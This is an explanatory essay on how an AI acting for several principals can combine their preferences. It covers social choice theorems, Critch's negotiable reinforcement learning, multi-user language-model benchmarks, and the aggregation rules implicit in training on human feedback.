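# How an AI serving many users should aggregate their preferences

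## What is the problem, and which rules could solve it?

Preference aggregation means turning what several people want into one decision. An AI system has to do it whenever it acts for more than one person. Suppose three researchers, A, B and C, share an AI agent that schedules jobs on their laboratory's computers. The agent must choose one of three plans. Plan X gives most of the machines to A's simulation, plan Y gives A a little more than the others, and plan Z serves all three equally. A wants X, B wants Y and C wants Z. The procedure the agent uses to turn these preferences into one choice is an aggregation rule, even if nobody wrote it down. A, B and C are the agent's principals, meaning the people or organizations it acts for. Users are the most familiar kind of principal, but a company or a government can be one too.

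In *Problems in AI Alignment that philosophers could potentially contribute to* (2019), Wei Dai asked, "How should an AI aggregate preferences between its users?" He also asked how two AIs that want to merge should combine their preferences. A reader objected that two AIs would presumably merge however they liked. Dai replied that he mostly meant how people should program them to merge, and added that an AI might also ask its operator what to do, so the operator should have an answer. In 2025 he wrote that a few philosophers had called his list of problems helpful but that he knew of no concrete follow-ups. One philosopher answered that academic philosophy already discusses several of the questions, including how to aggregate users' preferences. Indeed, most of the relevant theory comes from social choice theory, the study of collective decision procedures, which goes back to the eighteenth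 century. Its founders developed it with voters and governments in mind.

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, classify cases by how many humans delegate to how many AI systems. One person with one assistant is single/single delegation. Many people sharing one AI, as in the laboratory, is multi/single, which is the problem considered here. Many people with many interacting AIs is multi/multi. Critch and Krueger doubt that single/single cases will stay that way for long, because outsiders will want a share in the control of any powerful system and its creators may disagree about how to use it.

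In a forum post of the same year, Critch scored ten research areas for their helpfulness in preventing AI from causing human extinction or something comparably bad. He gave 7 out of 10 to computational social choice, which designs algorithms for group decisions, and 1 to preference learning, which mostly concerns what a single person wants. He called the scores entirely subjective, but he based them on an expectation that companies would sell AI that serves each customer well, and that society would then move too fast for people to follow, so algorithms would have to hold other algorithms accountable. He argued that governments can require this accountability only if the methods already exist, because a company can dismiss a demand that would take ten years to meet. He thought leaving the problem to future AIs was "a terrible idea", because people without a theory of their own could not check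 the answer.

### Whose preferences, and how to measure them

Seth Baum's *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) separates three decisions: standing (whose views count), measurement (how to find out what those views are) and aggregation (how to combine them). The first two have to be made before preferences can be combined. In his running example, a self-driving car that learns its speed from its occupants gives no standing to the people who breathe its exhaust. The effect across a fleet could be large, since one study he cites found a 13% spread in energy use per mile depending on the car's programming. Standing is harder to decide in other cases: about a quarter of humanity is under 15, future generations cannot speak for themselves, and AIs, if they ever counted, could be numerous enough to outvote everyone else.

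Measuring people's values is no easier. If an environmentalist drives fast, a self-driving car that learns by watching her will speed, but one that asks her how people ought to drive will slow down. Either method could arguably capture her real view. Baum also points to a review of 41 studies of how heavily people discount the future, in which the measured rates ran from minus 6% to infinity. Designers cannot simply "let the AI figure it out", because any process for deciding who counts has to begin with somebody's list of who counts. For example, women in the United States first got the vote because men voted to give it to them. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, also warns that people could manipulate a society's values to bias the AI that learns from them.

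Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, ask much the same questions: which people to consult, in what format (rankings, ratings, approvals, free text), and how to combine the results. They are more hopeful about the answers, and expect that consulting a broad group will make a system fairer, less likely to miss something important, and more widely accepted. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, object that choosing an aggregation rule is itself a moral decision, so social choice moves the ethical dispute to the choice of rule without settling it. The two papers disagree less than this suggests, because Conitzer and colleagues never offer a neutral rule and leave most of these choices open. The objection does apply to a developer who turns to voting,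 or to a constitution (a written set of principles that developers train an AI to follow), hoping to avoid taking an ethical position.

### Four rules

Suppose the laboratory has settled standing and measurement, so only A, B and C count, and the agent knows each one's utility for each plan. A utility is a number that represents how much a principal values an outcome. These numbers are assigned so that the principal prefers the option with the higher expected utility, which is the average over the option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If the agent runs no plan, each principal's utility is 0.

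| Plan | A | B | C | Sum | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 11 | 3 | 1 | 15 | 33 | 1 |
| Y | 6 | 5 | 3 | 14 | 90 | 3 |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 64 | 4 |

All three plans are Pareto optimal, because no switch between them helps one researcher without hurting another. Hardly anyone disputes that an AI should make a change that helps someone and hurts no one, but this principle does not rule out any of the three. X has the highest sum, Y the highest product, and Z the highest minimum. Y also wins a majority vote against each of the others, because B and C prefer it to X, and A and B prefer it to Z.

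The case for adding utilities rests mainly on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. As stated in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025), the theorem assumes that each person's evaluation of risky prospects follows expected utility theory, and that the group's evaluation does too. It also assumes that if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good for the group, and if it is also better for someone, it is better for the group. Given those premises, the group's evaluation must be a weighted sum of individual utilities.

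A simple example shows how the proof works. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both dislike coconuts. In the first gamble, a coin flip decides whether both get their favourite fruit or both get coconuts. In the second, it decides which of them gets their favourite, and the other gets a coconut. Ann has a 50% chance of an apple either way, and Bob has a 50% chance of a strawberry, so neither has a reason to prefer either gamble, and the group must rank them equally. If the group's value for two coconuts is set at zero, the first gamble is worth half the value of pleasing both, and the second is worth half the value of pleasing Ann alone plus half the value of pleasing Bob alone. Pleasing both must therefore be worth the sum of pleasing Ann alone and pleasing Bob alone.

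A critic who cares about equality can object that the first gamble always leaves Ann and Bob equal and the second never does, and that this matters even though neither of them minds in advance. But the forum post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, which applies the theorem to an AI meant to act for all of humanity, warns that any rule other than the theorem's can lead such an AI to a choice that is bad for every person. Suppose two users can have 4 each for certain, or toss a coin between (10, 0) and (0, 10). Both prefer the toss, which has an expected value of 5 for each. An AI that judges each final outcome by its lowest utility would refuse the toss, because one user gets 0 either way. It could apply its rule to expected utilities instead and accept the toss, but once the coin landed, it would rank either result below the certain 4 each.

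Harsanyi's theorem does not fix the weights given to each person's utility. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk get equal weights only by assuming that people's well-being is comparable and that it doesn't matter who has which level of it. The economist Amartya Sen objected that the theorem's utilities describe people's attitudes to risk and need not be proportional to their well-being. For example, if utility is the square root of well-being, two people with 5 units each have a total utility of 4.47, against 3.16 for one person with 10 and another with none, so adding utilities favours the worse off. The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities, which an AI's principals often will not.

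Bargaining theory starts from the fact that people can refuse. In 1950, John Nash asked what two bargainers should agree on, given a disagreement point, which is what each gets if they don't agree. His solution is the outcome with the largest product of gains over that point. He derived it from four conditions: the outcome is Pareto optimal; bargainers in identical positions get identical results; putting one person's utilities on a different scale doesn't change the outcome; and neither does removing options that weren't chosen. Only this solution meets all four, and the result extends to larger groups. A product drops steeply as any factor nears zero, so Y easily beats X, which has a higher total but leaves C with 1.

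The best-known defence of raising the worst-off comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that people choosing principles for their society without knowing their own place in it would protect themselves against the worst place. Rawls had in mind goods such as rights and income, not utilities. Harsanyi used nearly the same thought experiment to reach the opposite conclusion. His chooser has an equal chance of being anyone and so maximises the average, choosing X, which averages 5, over Z, which guarantees 4. They disagree about how cautious it is reasonable for the chooser to be. Rawls's caution is awkward here because the rule would still choose Z even if X gave A a thousand instead of 11.

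Majority voting needs only each person's ranking of the options, which is much less information than the other three rules need. For a choice between two options, the mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only rule that works for any combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and breaks a tie in favour of an option that gains a vote. With three or more options, the group can vote on each pair, and an option that beats every other, as Y does here, is called a Condorcet winner. But majority voting ignores how much each person has at stake. For example, when the group picks Y over X, A loses 5, while B and C gain 2 each.

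### What rankings allow

There may be no Condorcet winner. If C ranked X above Y, leaving Z on top, then X would beat Y, Y would beat Z, and Z would beat X, each by two votes to one. Reasonable rules can then pick different winners. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options, A, B and C, in which one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. C wins under the Borda count, which gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second. A wins under instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places. B wins under ranked pairs, which drops the narrowest of the three majorities. The usual way of training AI on human feedback comes close to the Borda count, according to results surveyed in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026).

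The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble is general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives the exact statement. With two or more people and at least three options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking meets all five of these conditions:

- it accepts every possible combination of individual rankings;
- its output is a complete ranking without cycles;
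- if everyone prefers x to y, so does the group;
- the group's ranking of x and y depends only on how individuals rank x and y;
- there is no dictator, a person whose strict preferences the group always adopts.

Pairwise majority voting fails only the second condition, and only for some sets of preferences. If the options lie along a line and each person likes them less the further they are from that person's favourite, cycles cannot arise, and with an odd number of voters the median voter's favourite wins. The three researchers' preferences fit this pattern when the plans are ordered X, Y, Z, with B as the median voter. Most practical voting rules give up the fourth condition instead, and let the choice between x and y depend on other options. A third approach is to collect more information than rankings.

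Arrow took the preferences as given. The philosopher Allan Gibbard (1973) and the economist Mark Satterthwaite (1975) asked whether people would report them truthfully. They proved that no rule can be strategyproof, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, if it accepts every combination of rankings, always names a single winner, has at least three options that could win, and has no dictator. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, fifteen people use the Borda count and z beats x by 52 points to 51. If one voter who prefers x to z misreports her ranking by swapping her first two choices and her last two, x wins by 52 to 51. Her ballot ranks x above z both times, so the example also shows that the Borda count breaks Arrow's fourth condition.

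This is less serious than it looks, because a strategic voter needs to know a good deal about how others will vote, and for some rules the calculation is very hard. The theorem also doesn't apply when there are only two options, or when the options lie along a line and each person prefers those nearer their favorite. Conitzer and colleagues give an example of the second case, in which one person thinks an AI's response deserves a 3 and two others say 6. If the system averages the ratings, the first person can report 0 and pull the result from 5 down to 4, nearer to the 3 they wanted. If it takes the median, the result is 6 whatever rating they report.

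### Comparing people, and paying for alternatives

Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's theorem still holds when we collect utilities instead of rankings, as long as nobody can compare one person's utilities with another's. Interpersonal comparisons help, and different rules need different kinds. Adding up utilities requires comparing gains and losses, to judge whether one person gains more from something than another loses, while the worst-off rule requires comparing levels, to judge whether one person is worse off than another.

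If we multiply all of C's utilities by 5, C's preferences stay the same, including preferences between gambles, so none of C's choices could reveal which set of numbers is right. But the sums become 19 for X, 26 for Y and 28 for Z, so the sum rule picks Z instead of X. The lowest utilities become 3, 5 and 4, so the worst-off rule picks Y instead of Z. The vote still picks Y. The product rule does too, because every product is multiplied by 5.

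Principals who understand this will lie about their numbers to get the option they want. Under the sum, C should claim the larger numbers. Under the worst-off rule, principals benefit from reporting low numbers. If B divides all its figures by 5, the minimums become 0.6 for X, 1 for Y and 0.8 for Z, so B's favourite, Y, wins.

A natural fix is to put everyone on a common scale before adding, as the forum post on Harsanyi's theorem suggests. If each researcher's best plan scores 1 and their worst scores 0, Y wins with 1.95 against 1.50 for Z and 1.00 for X, however much C inflates the numbers. But the scale now depends on which plans are available. Adding a plan W with utilities (−9, −5, 1), which nobody prefers to any other plan, changes the totals to 2.55 for Z, 2.42 for Y and 1.80 for X, so Z wins instead. The fix is also a moral judgement, because it treats a person who is content with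 cheap food as no better off than one who is content only with caviar, so long as each gets their favourite.

Nash's rule avoids comparing people by measuring every plan against the disagreement point, so that point can determine which plan wins. With the original numbers, suppose C can now rent a machine elsewhere, which is worth 2 to C. C would reject plan X, which gives C only 1. The gains from Y are now 6, 5 and 1, with a product of 30. The gains from Z are 4, 4 and 2, with a product of 32, so the rule picks Z. (If the agent may randomise, a lottery that runs Z about 57% of the time and Y otherwise does slightly better.) C gets a better deal only because of the outside option. Nobody's wishes have changed, and C would have stayed under Y, which already gave C more than the rented machine would.

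In a real AI system, the users with the best alternatives will often be those who already have the most money or power. A designer could avoid rewarding that advantage by setting the disagreement point at, say, an equal share of the machines, regardless of what each person could get alone. This is a defensible moral choice, but Nash's four conditions don't determine whether to make it.

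## How should one AI act for principals who want and believe different things?

Harsanyi's theorem does not cover principals who disagree about how likely each outcome is. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proved that a Pareto optimal AI serving such principals must behave as if it were settling a bet between them. Over time, it must give more weight to the wishes of whichever principal better predicted what it observes.

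Critch's motive was to make shared AI more attractive than a race. He imagines two nations considering whether to build a very powerful AI together. If they cannot agree on what it should do, each may build its own, and the competition leaves both with less time to make their systems safe. On a smaller scale, a couple who cannot agree how a household robot should handle their conflicting commands might buy two robots. Asking whose values a shared system ought to serve is pointless, he argues, if nobody finds sharing attractive enough to build one. He therefore looked for policies that every party would welcome in advance, and named the framework negotiable reinforcement learning. (A policy is a complete plan that specifies what the AI does after every possible series of observations.)

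### A bet about a cake

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, give an example in which Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. The robot could split the cake evenly, or it could give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Before they see the cake, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this bet, so both prefer it to an even split, which is worth 20 to each.

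| Policy | Alice expects | Bob expects | Combined utility once the cake arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split evenly | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| All to whoever was right | 27 | 27 | 30 |
| All to Alice if red, split if green | 29 | 18 | 30 or 40 |
| All to Alice | 30 | 0 | 30 |

A robot that adds up utilities with fixed weights cannot make this bet. If Alice's weight is r and Bob's is 1 − r, giving Alice the whole cake scores 30r, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r), and splitting it scores 20. Bob therefore gets everything when r is below one-third, Alice gets everything when r is above two-thirds, and they share when r is in between, whatever the colour. When r is exactly one-third or two-thirds, two options tie and the robot could use the colour to choose between them, but one owner would still expect no more than 20.

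### The theorem

A principal's prior is the set of probabilities that the principal assigns before the AI has observed anything. Suppose two principals start with weights w₁ and w₂, which add up to 1. (The result extends to any number of principals.) A policy is Pareto optimal if and only if, for some such weights, the AI always chooses the action a that maximises

w₁ · P₁(o) · E₁[U₁ | o, a] + w₂ · P₂(o) · E₂[U₂ | o, a]

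Here o is everything the AI has observed so far, and P₁(o) is the probability that principal 1's prior assigned to those observations, given the AI's past actions. E₁[U₁ | o, a] is the utility that principal 1 would now expect from action a under their own beliefs. The AI multiplies each principal's weight by the probability that principal assigned to the observations, and it calculates each principal's expected utility using that principal's beliefs.

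Suppose Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 and the cake is red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so Alice has 90% of the total weight. Giving her the whole cake scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5 and splitting it scores 10, so the robot gives her all of it. The robot splits the cake unless one person has more than two-thirds of the total weight, so it makes the bet only if Alice and Bob are each more than two-thirds sure. If both were 60% sure, the bet would be worth 18 to each, and they would rather share, which is worth 20.

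Small disagreements can add up over time. If Alice assigns 60% probability to each of ten observations that then occur, and Bob assigns each 40%, her weight grows about 58-fold relative to his.

The proof relies on an imaginary coin. Because the AI can choose at random between policies at the start, it can achieve any mixture of their results. It follows from basic geometry that every Pareto optimal policy maximises w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂] for some pair of weights, with both expectations taken before the AI observes anything. Suppose a coin lands on Alice's side with probability w₁ and on Bob's with probability w₂. If it lands on Alice's side, the world works as she believes and only her utility counts, and likewise for Bob. An agent that never sees the coin has the weighted sum above as its expected utility, so its best policy is Pareto optimal for Alice and Bob. When the agent observes o, it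 updates its probabilities for the coin by Bayes' rule, which multiplies w₁ by P₁(o) and w₂ by P₂(o).

If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, P₁(o) and P₂(o) are always equal and cancel out, so the weights never change and the result is Harsanyi's weighted sum. Critch calls the coin a fiction, since predicting well does not make anyone's wishes correct. But he suggests that a person who acted roughly this way might experience the shift in weights as finding the answer to a moral question.

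### A test in a grid world

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built such an agent and ran it in a simulated grid. Principal 1 wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed its moves always succeed. Principal 2 wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed the ground is icy, so each move fails with probability 0.2 and takes the agent to a neighbouring square instead.

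In the first run, every move succeeded. The agent set off towards goal 2, but each successful move cut principal 2's weight by a fifth relative to principal 1's. After eight successes the ratio was about 17% of its starting value, and at frame 9 the agent turned towards goal 1. The second run took place on ice, and the first move went astray. Principal 1 had given this a probability of zero, so principal 1's weight fell to zero and the agent headed for goal 2. No later observation could have restored the weight, because zero times anything is zero. Under this rule, a principal who claims to be certain of something loses all influence if it turns out to be false.

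Desai and colleagues also estimated the reward that the losing principal would expect during each run. From every point on the agent's path, they simulated 100 continuations in a world that worked as that principal believed, and averaged the rewards. Principal 2's expected reward stayed high until the agent turned at frame 9, then fell sharply. Principal 1's collapsed after the first slip.

### Would the principals accept the bet?

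They ran these simulations because a principal who expects little more from the AI may be tempted to end the cooperation. Critch and Russell likewise say that such contracts could help negotiations only if the parties will still uphold them after the bets are settled. Once the cake turns out to be red, Bob gains nothing by honouring the deal. The theorem covers only what the principals agree to in advance, not what they might do to the AI later. This is a serious gap in the case that motivated the work, because a nation that has lost its influence over a powerful AI might have both the means and a reason to break the agreement.

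In the reviews published by the machine-learning conference NIPS (2018), one reviewer called the paper "conceptually genius" but doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality, since they often prefer a fair outcome to an efficient one that is unfair to somebody. The theorem can account for a dislike of unequal outcomes. If Alice and Bob disliked unequal shares so much that a whole cake was worth only 22 to each, the bet would be worth 19.8 and they would choose to share. But the theorem cannot account for someone who thinks the procedure itself is unfair, whatever its outcome. The same reviewer pointed out that people may be unable or unwilling to state their beliefs precisely enough for the AI to use them.

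Several economists would deny that the agreement between Alice and Bob justifies the bet. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls unanimity spurious when people prefer the same option for different reasons, and argues that such unanimity has no moral force. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, discuss two men who agree to fight a duel because each expects to win. The cake bet is similar. Whatever colour the cake turns out to be, the bet gives Alice and Bob a combined utility of 30, but an even split would have given them 40.

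Gilboa and colleagues would apply the Pareto principle only to choices for which everyone has the same relevant beliefs. They show that the group's utility is then a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, and its probabilities are a weighted average of theirs. With equal weights, Alice and Bob's average probability for red is 50%, which makes the bet worth 15 to each, so the robot would split the cake.

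Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, argue that beliefs can be wrong but tastes cannot. A trade based on different tastes is fine, but one that depends on incompatible beliefs suggests that someone is wrong. They would count a change as an improvement only if a single set of beliefs could justify it to everyone. The cake bet fails this test because Alice would need the probability of red to be above two-thirds and Bob would need it to be below one-third.

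Critch and Russell could reply that their theorem assumes the principals know each other's beliefs and have already revised their own as much as they want to, leaving what they call a "persistent disagreement". If Alice has heard Bob out and is still 90% sure of red, a robot that refuses the bet overrules both of its owners, who might then prefer separate robots. This is a good answer to anyone who suspects that the two haven't talked enough, but a weaker one to Mongin, who already assumes that everyone is rational and reflective and objects to the conflict between their reasons. The reply also works better for a private contract, in which the parties bear their own losses, than for an AI that makes public decisions affecting people who never agreed to any bet.

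The assumption is also unrealistic, Critch concedes, when Alice knows that Bob has seen evidence she hasn't. She would want his information and might give up some of her weight to get it. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) argues that the economists' alternative has a related weakness, because even the restricted Pareto principle can require a choice that everyone would reject if they pooled their private information. Both problems are reasons for a shared AI to help its principals exchange information before it settles any bets between them.

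### Starting weights and honest reports

The theorem determines how the weights must change, but not where they start. If Alice starts with 0.9 and Bob with 0.1, the robot gives Alice all of a red cake and splits a green one. Alice then expects 29 and Bob 18, which is less than he would get from an even split. This policy is Pareto optimal, and so is giving Alice everything. Critch therefore says that an acceptable policy must be Pareto optimal and also leave each party at least as well off as without an agreement. Nash's bargaining solution is one way to choose among such policies. If Alice and Bob have equally good alternatives, it gives them 27 each.

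Principals can also gain by lying about their beliefs, although another reviewer for NIPS thought the rule would prevent this because it favours a principal whose model predicts well. In the cake example, suppose the starting weights are equal and Bob is honest. Alice is 90% sure of red but claims to think the two colours are equally likely. If the cake is red, her weight is 0.25 against Bob's 0.05, and she still gets all of it. If it is green, her weight is 0.25 against 0.45, which is enough to get her half. By her true beliefs, she now expects 29 instead of 27, and Bob expects less. Critch lists such incentives among the problems he has not solved.

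People can also mislead an AI that learns what they want by watching them. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang et al., 2020) studies a robot that has to infer several people's preferences from their behaviour, and shows that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to it. If the robot copies the average of two demonstrations, people can exaggerate, just as they can with averaged ratings. Someone who wants a room at 22 degrees and sees the other person set the thermostat to 18 should set it to 26. In a grid-world experiment, an honest demonstration worked best for one simulated person when the other valued some of the same things, but a misleading one worked better when the other valued something else entirely.

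People have less reason to lie when they have to live with what they demonstrate, for instance because they operate the machine themselves before it takes over. In a follow-up, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) analysed a vote among three people with three options. When votes had no direct consequences, a third of a voter's possible preferences were open to manipulation. When voters cared as much about their own choice as about the robot's, the share fell to a ninth. But the paper's guarantee of complete honesty requires people to care far more about their own demonstration than about what the robot does afterwards, over ten times as much if rewards are whole numbers up to 10. People are unlikely to do so with a powerful AI, because its later actions would matter most to them.

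### Language models with several users

Current chatbots are poorly set up for more than one principal. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that the usual message format has a single role for the user. A developer who wants a model to serve a team has to put everyone's messages into that one role, labelled with their names.

Yang and colleagues tested 26 language models on three kinds of office task with simulated coworkers. In the first, between 2 and 10 people gave instructions that could conflict, and the model had to follow the person with more authority. For example, a chief executive might order a halt to a project that an engineer wanted to continue. In the second, the model guarded confidential information, such as a salary database. It had to answer authorised users and refuse everyone else, including people who lied about their authorisation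 or pressured it. In the third, it had to find a meeting time, and in half the cases people revealed some of their constraints only when asked.

The researchers fixed the aggregation rule in each task: strict rank in the first, a list of authorised users in the second, and equal weights in the third. They were therefore testing whether a model can apply a rule it has been given, which is easier than choosing a fair one. These four models had the highest average scores, out of 100:

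| Model | Choosing which instructions to follow | Keeping secrets | Serving authorised users | Arranging meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol kept almost every secret but failed about 40% of the people entitled to an answer. Claude Sonnet 5 was more helpful but leaked more, and its privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 in the tenth. Conflict between users also made most models worse at following instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy was 94.2% when instructions were compatible and 86.8% when they conflicted.

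Having several principals did not always cause these errors. When the researchers removed every request except a top-ranking user's from each conflict, two of four older models improved, one barely changed and one got worse. The effect was much clearer in scheduling meetings, where all four models' success rates rose by 15 to 32 percentage points when a single organiser spoke for everyone, with the same calendars and constraints. GPT-5.2 went from 63.0% to 94.4% when it had all the information from the start. More of the difficulty therefore came from keeping track of separate people than from the scheduling.

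A model may also apply weights that nobody gave it. In another test, Yang and colleagues gave the most authority to the person with the most junior job title and told the models to ignore titles. Three of the four models did as well as before, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 6.7 points, which suggests it was still deferring to seniority.

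## What rule does training on human feedback apply, and is there a better one?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method, annotators read two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. The developer pools these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives every response a score, and then trains the language model to produce responses with high scores. Annotators disagree, so fitting a single set of scores to all of them is one way of combining their preferences, even though nobody has to choose an aggregation rule.

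The scores rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(y) is the score of response y, the probability that an annotator prefers y to another response z is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z)))

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A response wins 73% of the time if it is one point ahead and 88% if it is two points ahead. The developer picks the scores that make the annotators' actual choices as likely as possible. Because the formula has a single set of scores for all annotators, it treats their disagreements as random error.

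When the developer trains the language model to raise its average score, a penalty keeps it from moving too far from the original model. In the ideal case, training multiplies the original probability of each response y by e^(s·r(y)), where r(y) is the response's score, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The number s sets how strongly the scores affect the probabilities.

### A compromise beats the majority's favourite

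Halpern and colleagues explain that a reward model's scores rank responses in the same order as the Borda count, provided there are plenty of comparisons and the model can give any response any score. Here, a response's Borda score is the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. Part of the ranking result dates from the mathematician Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on scoring tournaments.

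Suppose 55 annotators rank three responses a, b, c, and the other 45 rank them b, c, a. A majority prefers a to each of its rivals, so a is the Condorcet winner. Its Borda score is 0.55, because it beats b 55% of the time and c 55% of the time. But b beats a 45% of the time and c every time, which averages 0.725, and c scores only 0.225. So b gets the highest reward. The best-fitting rewards are about 0.53 for b, 0 for a and −0.99 for c, which produce these predictions:

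| Comparison | Annotators who prefer the first | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| a against b | 55% | 37% |
| a against c | 55% | 73% |
| b against c | 100% | 82% |

Every prediction is wrong, but the errors cancel when averaged for each response. The two predictions for response a still average 55%, and the averages for b and c are right too. The proof depends on these averages matching. If a response's predicted average were below its actual average, raising its reward would improve the fit, so at the best fit the two must be equal. A higher reward always means a higher predicted average, so the rewards must rank the responses in the same order as the Borda scores.

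If the original language model gave each response a third of the time, training with s = 1 would raise b's share to 55%, and training with s = 5 would raise it to 93%. Without c in the data, a would win by 55 to 45, even though nobody would have changed their mind about a and b.

Response b may be the right choice, since nobody ranks it last and 45 people rank a last. But critics have long complained that the Borda count favours bland responses over ones that some people love and others hate. Developers may also change the rule unintentionally. Many train on the majority vote for each pair of responses, which, according to Halpern and colleagues, ranks each response by how many others it beats in these votes. In the example, that would put a first.

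### Near-duplicates and a reversed consensus

The Borda score depends on which alternatives are in the data, and language models often produce the same answer in many wordings. If the data contained nine equally good versions of a, along with b and c, each version of a would score 0.51 and b would score 0.505, so a would win even though the annotators' opinions are the same as before. In 2025, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang proposed giving a response less weight when many others resemble it, so that nine versions of a would count about as much as one. Halpern and colleagues point out that somebody still has to decide when two responses are similar.

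Another failure occurs when the reward model cannot give each response its own score. A real reward model calculates scores from features of the text, so that it can score responses nobody has compared. Suppose its only feature is length, and every annotator prefers a 100-word answer to a 110-word one, and both to a 10-word one. The best fit rewards length, because the 10-word answer loses to much longer ones. The 110-word answer therefore scores highest, although everyone prefers the 100-word answer.

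Ge, Halpern and colleagues proved in 2024 that a reward model can reverse a unanimous preference in this way whenever its scores are a weighted sum of fixed features. Their proof covers a broad family of training methods that includes Bradley–Terry, and later work extended it to more flexible reward models. The theorem doesn't show that such reversals are common. They should be rarer in a model with thousands of features than in one that measures only length.

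### Strong and weak preferences

Even a perfect reward model cannot recover how much people care if each annotator makes only one comparison. A 50–50 split between two responses could mean that nobody cares which one they get, or that half the annotators badly want one and half badly want the other.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much total utility this can lose. The distortion of a rule is the worst-case ratio between the best achievable total utility and the total utility the rule delivers. A distortion of 1 means the rule always achieves the best total, and a distortion of 2 means it may deliver only half of it.

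Gölz and colleagues put everyone's utilities between 0 and 1, and use one number, η, for how reliably people choose the response they value more. When η is near 0, people choose almost at random. When η is 5, someone who values one response 0.1 more than another chooses it 62% of the time, and someone who values it 1 more chooses it 99% of the time. When η is 50, people choose the response they value more at least 99% of the time in both cases, so one can learn little from their choices about which difference is larger.

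In a case similar to the one in their proof, η is 5, and 20% of annotators value response a at 1 and every other response at 0. The remaining 80% value a at 0 and every other response at 0.1. Response a wins about half its comparisons, because the first group nearly always chooses it and the second rejects it only 62% of the time. The other responses also win half their comparisons with each other, so no rule based on these comparisons can distinguish a from the rest. Yet a has an average utility of 0.2, and each of the others has 0.08. If there are many responses, any such rule will almost never choose a, and people will get about two-fifths of the utility they could have had.

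For large η, no rule that uses one comparison per annotator can guarantee a distortion below about η/2. Standard training has a distortion of at least about η and at most on the order of η².

These figures assume that training can move the language model any distance from the original. When that distance is limited, Gölz and colleagues found that the distortion of standard training can grow exponentially with η. In their example, annotators almost always compare a and b with a third response, c, rather than with each other, and the original model hardly ever gives c. The scores of a and b then depend on how each does against c, so a tiny group that loves b can raise its score above that of a, even though most people like a slightly better. Because training cannot make c common, the trained model mostly gives b.

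Haghtalab later co-wrote a paper that makes this look less serious. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) traces the exponential loss to the mismatch between the responses that annotators compare and the ones the original model gives. Without a mismatch, a version of standard training that caps the rewards has a distortion of order η, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. The loss is still moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. Developers can therefore avoid the worst results by having annotators compare responses from the model they are about to train.

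### A lottery that no other lottery beats

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2024, compares responses directly instead of scoring them. It looks for a policy whose responses win at least half their comparisons, on average, against those of any other policy. For a single prompt, this policy is a maximal lottery, which is a set of probabilities for the possible responses that no other set beats on average. If one response wins a majority against every other, the lottery always picks it, so in the example with 100 annotators it picks a. If the majorities form a cycle, the lottery chooses among those responses at random. For example, if X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, all by two votes to one, each response gets a probability of one-third. Researchers approximate the lottery by training a model against versions of itself.

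Gölz and colleagues proved that Nash learning has a distortion of about η/2, which is the best guarantee possible for any rule that uses the same data. The proof starts from the fact that no policy wins more than half its comparisons against the lottery, including the policy with the highest average utility. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that policy's average utility can therefore be at most about η/2 times the lottery's. This guarantee holds whichever responses the annotators compare, and however close to the original model the new one has to stay.

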